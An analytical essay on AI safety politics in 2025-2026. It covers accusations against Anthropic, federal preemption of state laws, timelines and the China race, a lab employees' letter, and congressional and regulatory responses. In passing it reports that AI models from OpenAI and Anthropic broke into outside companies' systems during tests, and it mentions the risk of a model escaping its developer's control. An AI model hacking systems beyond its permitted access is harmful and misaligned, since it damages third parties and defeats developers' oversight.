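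Anthropic also can't have caused most state AI legislation. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted about 100 AI measures enacted in 38 states in 2025, but they covered subjects ranging from chatbots to government purchasing, and few concerned catastrophic risk.

Critics repeated the accusation in 2026 with more emphasis on money. Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) reported in September that Republicans in Congress were dismissing apocalyptic warnings as a money grab. *‘Panic-inducing’* (Stan, 2026) reported that in October Senator Bernie Moreno accused Amodei of an "alarmist approach" ahead of Anthropic's stock offering and called his comments "panic-inducing". This version is hard to reconcile with Sacks's, since a company about to sell shares would normally want less regulation.

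### Attempts to override state laws

If the backlash had seriously weakened safety advocates, their opponents should have been able to stop new state laws, which they tried to do several times. In May 2025, the House of Representatives voted to bar states from regulating AI for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. In December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The Federal Register's *Executive Order No. 14365. Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opens by justifying the policy with the need for American "dominance across many domains". It singles out for criticism Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which does not address extinction. Business opposition to fifty sets of rules explains the order at least as well as anger at safety advocates does.

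The order didn't stop states from legislating on AI safety. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, a safety law for frontier models, later that month, and Illinois has since passed a similar law, SB 315. Advocates of such laws were making progress in the same months that their opponents called them discredited.

There is some evidence that extreme forecasts make advocates less credible to individual lawmakers. In *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026), a senior House Democrat said that people who bring "extreme predictions" usually undermine their own credibility, and that Coxon was wrong. The same lawmaker disbelieved the forecast of extinction but still wanted Congress to understand AI better and supported a special committee on it.

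### Marcus's acceleration argument

In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Gary Marcus argues that warnings of AGI within a few years helped the labs they were supposed to restrain. The warnings gave AI companies free publicity and persuaded the White House that language models were critical to national survival. Officials then wanted control of the technology. When Amodei refused to let the Pentagon use his company's models for mass surveillance or for autonomous drones without human supervision, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth turned to Altman, who signed what Marcus considers a weak contract. Marcus fears that the military will now use unreliable AI in war, and that nobody will listen to warnings when real AGI is near.

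The writer Casey Mock says the forecasts of safety advocates have been wrong "nearly without exception". His deeper criticism is that they expected officials to respond sensibly to careful arguments and never planned for officials who were impulsive or ideological. That criticism doesn't depend on the accuracy of their forecasts, because an adviser can be right about a technology and still be naive about what a government will do with the information.

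Forecasters who expected rapid progress have generally been closer to the truth about AI's abilities than those who expected little, even if they were often wrong about exact dates, so Mock's claim about accuracy is mistaken. It is also uncertain how much hype contributed to the government's interest in AI, because officials considered AI strategically important before most of the warnings Marcus has in mind. The Pentagon began using AI to analyse drone footage in 2017, the year China announced that it intended to lead the world in AI by 2030. The United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, the month before ChatGPT's release.

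The founding of the labs supports his argument better. In February 2023, Altman wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest people to warn of human extinction from AI, had done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else. He credited Yudkowsky with helping DeepMind get funding and playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been needling a critic, but warnings about a very powerful technology plausibly attracted people who wanted to build it first and more safely.

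### Short timelines and the race with China

People have also used short timelines to argue for competing harder with China. In January 2025, Amodei's essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* predicted that AI smarter than almost all humans would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027, and argued that the United States should therefore keep advanced chips from China. In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI.

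Whether a warning encourages a country to slow down or to race depends on which danger people take from it. Suppose that slowing down alone would reduce the chance of an AI catastrophe by r, but would raise the chance that a rival gains a decisive lead by w. If a catastrophe would cost A and the rival's lead would cost B, slowing down makes sense when

r × A > w × B

Suppose A is 100, B is 40, and slowing down alone cuts the chance of catastrophe by 2 percentage points but gives the rival a gain of 10. The benefit is 2 and the loss is 4, so racing looks better. If the two countries slow down together and can check on each other, the rival might gain only 2 percentage points. The loss would then fall to 0.8, and slowing down would look better.

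A warning that AI will soon be extremely powerful raises both A and B. Someone who believes in the power but not in the catastrophe will conclude that the country must race. Trump responded to Coxon's resignation this way, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic研究员警告“AI灭绝人类”后，美议员呼吁政府拿出行动* (凤凰网, 2026). He said he was not worried that AI would cause human extinction, but that the country would be in a very bad position if it lost the AI race.

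Safety advocates can answer that they have opposed the race from the beginning. The 2023 pause letter criticized an "out-of-control race" between labs and called for all of them to stop at once, because stopping alone would achieve little. Advocates have since focused on reducing w through agreements that each side can verify. This is a good defense of their intentions, but it doesn't show that their warnings had the intended effect. Amodei's essay makes the defense harder for Anthropic, which has both warned about racing and cited a short timeline when urging the government to stay ahead.

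### Warnings and events in 2026

In 2026, governments had to respond to warnings and to actual incidents within a few months of each other.

| Date | What happened | Type |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic revealed the hacking skill of Claude Mythos Preview | Test result and warning |
| Early June | Trump signed an order on voluntary oversight of advanced models | Government action |
| 4 June | Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI | Warning |
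| June and July | Officials restricted models from Anthropic and OpenAI | Government action |
| July | Two House members introduced the FRONTIER Act | Bill |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked outside companies | Incident |
| 28 July | Lab employees published a letter on pacing AI | Warning |
| 8 September | Coxon resigned from Anthropic | Warning |
| Mid-October | The Federal Trade Commission confirmed an investigation | Government action |
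| 4 December | Bloomberg reported that the European Commission planned investigations | Government action |

The first federal actions followed tests of Mythos Preview, which had found security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) credits this disclosure with pushing the administration to act as the industry's gatekeeper. Trump's June order calls for voluntary cooperation with the government and doesn't require developers to get a license. Some of its tasks resemble those in the Biden order he had revoked, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The test results had persuaded the administration to restore part of a policy it had rejected when the danger was mostly hypothetical.

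Restrictions on individual models were harsher. Anthropic had to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials decided it had similar abilities. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Nolan (2026) described the process as having few rules and little transparency.

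### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of several frontier labs published a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then be too fast for people to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. The letter had 1,134 signatories on its first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and more than 1,200 by the next day.

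The letter came a week after OpenAI's disclosure, and Nolan describes it as a response to the alarm the break-in caused. But the letter is about automated research, the subject of Anthropic's June warning, and doesn't mention the break-in. Employees of rival companies would also have needed time to agree on the wording, so they may have begun drafting it before 21 July. The break-in probably did more to attract signatures than to determine what the letter asked for.

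Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces a count of signatories at the three leading labs, with staff numbers taken from LinkedIn.

| Lab | Share who signed | Staff | Signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 5,567 | 546 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 10,473 | 350 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 10,219 | 199 |
| All three labs | 4.2% | 26,259 | 1,095 |

Anthropic's staff were about five times as likely to sign the letter as Google DeepMind's. They may be more worried, or the letter may have circulated more widely at Anthropic, whose chief executive signed it. The other 96% of staff at the three labs include people who disagreed with the letter and people who never saw it, so the totals are a poor guide to average opinion. But the signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Meta's chief scientist and several Anthropic co-founders, which shows that some senior figures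 at competing companies were concerned about the pace of AI.

Some people immediately suspected hype or regulatory capture. Robert O'Callahan, a signatory, answered that he knew some of the others and believed they were sincere. In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026), he suggests that critics look for hidden motives partly because it would be disturbing if the signatories meant what they wrote.

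Nate Soares made the opposite complaint, that the employees were understating the danger. They had written that a better future was "not guaranteed". Soares thought this a strange way to describe a dispute over whether the chance of destroying civilization is between 2% and 20% or above 90%. If engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, he wrote, officials would close it at once. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was soft but defended it, arguing that a blunter letter would have attracted fewer signatures. If he is right, the need for wide agreement makes joint statements milder than many of their signatories' own views, whereas the labs are usually accused of exaggerating.

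### Congress after Coxon's resignation

Coxon's resignation produced a faster political response than the employees' letter had. Lichtenberg reported that Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, called the risk "scary as hell" within about two days. Cruz also pointed to legislation on AI's "catastrophic risks", according to BNN Bloomberg's *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026). His reaction was notable because he had led the Senate campaign for the ban on state AI laws a year earlier. Senator Bernie Sanders announced that he and Representative Greg Casar would introduce a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Axios reported that Sanders was also arranging a briefing for senators on AI's dangers.

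The warning mainly gave Sanders an opportunity to promote a view he already held. In December 2025, nine months before Coxon resigned, he had called for a halt to new data centers. Others also promoted ideas that matched their earlier views. Representative Ted Lieu wanted a law requiring a "kill switch" in AI systems. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican who had introduced the kill switch bill with Lieu, urged caution in regulating because "we need AI to flourish".

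Little of this became law. Solender found that dozens of members wanted action, but the House had four working days left before the November election. Its Republican leaders planned a vote on a data center bill and gave no sign of a broader effort on AI. Many Democrats talked about acting in 2027 if they won a majority.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft of the FRONTIER Act in June and introduced it in July, two months before the September panic. It was the most substantial safety bill in Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, notes that AI safety was much less prominent in politics when the bill was introduced. The act was therefore not a product of the panic, though its sponsors had seen what Mythos Preview could do.

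### Anthropic's draft bill

In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court. Under these rules, officials could have blocked OpenAI's models over the July break-ins only by showing that something far worse was about to happen.

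Safety advocates thought the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Outside evaluators would check the labs' models, but the evaluators could certify themselves and take payment from the labs. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that judges would have to consider the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of leaving it available. Both bills would override state laws such as SB 53, but Anthropic's would also stop state courts and legislatures from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. But Hashim found some improvements over the FRONTIER Act, including better rules on company security.

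*Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) reported that the draft put Anthropic on the defensive. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's work with the federal government, replied that the thresholds came from California law. He said courts should apply a meaningful standard because officials could abuse a power to halt models, and he promised to revise the section on state laws. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argued that the government should be able to withdraw a dangerous model first and defend the decision in court afterwards, because some AI accidents might be irreversible.

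The draft is evidence against Sacks's theory, because a company that spread fear to get strict rules would be unlikely to write such lenient ones. It also fits poorly with the view that Anthropic's fears determine what it does. Hashim explains the draft as an attempt by Anthropic to protect itself after unpredictable federal restrictions had recently hurt it. Anthropic could sincerely fear AI and also worry about how officials would regulate it.

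Amodei has since moved closer to his critics. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that on 30 November he proposed five kinds of regulation, which met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. The proposals include mandatory testing, evaluators with the same access as employees, and waiting periods to slow AI systems' work on their successors. *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that a week later he admitted the leaked draft would have overridden too many state laws and said that federal rules should mainly be a minimum. The bills that Anthropic supports in 2027 will show whether its lobbying matches its warnings.

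### Investigations after the break-ins

The regulators' investigations followed incidents rather than forecasts. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had demanded documents from Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation it began that summer. The FTC is using its long-standing power over unfair and deceptive business practices. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the European Commission planned to formally investigate the same two companies, possibly starting that month. Both companies had disclosed break-ins by their models.

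The European Commission could consider this step because of the AI Act, which the EU proposed in 2021 and expanded to cover general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared. Since August 2026, the act has allowed the commission to evaluate such models and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Some lawyers argue that an exemption for research means the act does not cover the test incidents. If they are wrong, officials can respond to the incidents under a law written when the danger was largely theoretical.

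Congress had passed no comparable law, so American officials used export controls and consumer protection rules written for other purposes. Early warnings seem to matter most when they lead legislators to give officials powers before an incident, because passing a new law afterward may take years.

### The cost of ignoring an accurate warning

Ignoring a warning is sometimes the right decision, because precautions cost money and don't always work. Suppose that a precaution costs C a year and would prevent a share e of disasters that each cost L. It is worth paying for when the yearly probability of disaster, p, satisfies

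p > C / (e × L)

A testing and reporting program that costs $50 million a year and prevents a quarter of disasters costing $20 billion is worthwhile if the yearly risk is above 1%. A year-long halt to AI development might prevent 90% of such disasters but cost $200 billion. Even a certain $20 billion disaster would not justify the halt, which would need a much larger danger, such as extinction. The same warning can therefore justify one policy and not another. Deepfake laws do poorly by this standard because they probably prevent little harm, while reporting requirements do well because they cost little.

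Delay also does harm when a warning is accurate. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. If a law takes two years to pass and AI systems gain a dangerous ability in one, legislators who wait for proof will be at least a year late.

More than 16 months passed between the revocation of Biden's order and Trump's order of June 2026. Officials had to improvise when models with serious hacking skills appeared. Customers around the world lost access to two Anthropic models for weeks, and Mowshowitz argues that this damaged relations with allies and American technology's reputation for reliability. A tested procedure might have reduced both harms.

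Biden's order required companies to report what their tests had found, but that probably wouldn't have prevented the break-ins by AI models. Anthropic did not discover until July 2026 that one of its models had broken into a real system in January, and a company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed. A reporting rule would have helped only if labs had also been required to monitor their tests more closely.
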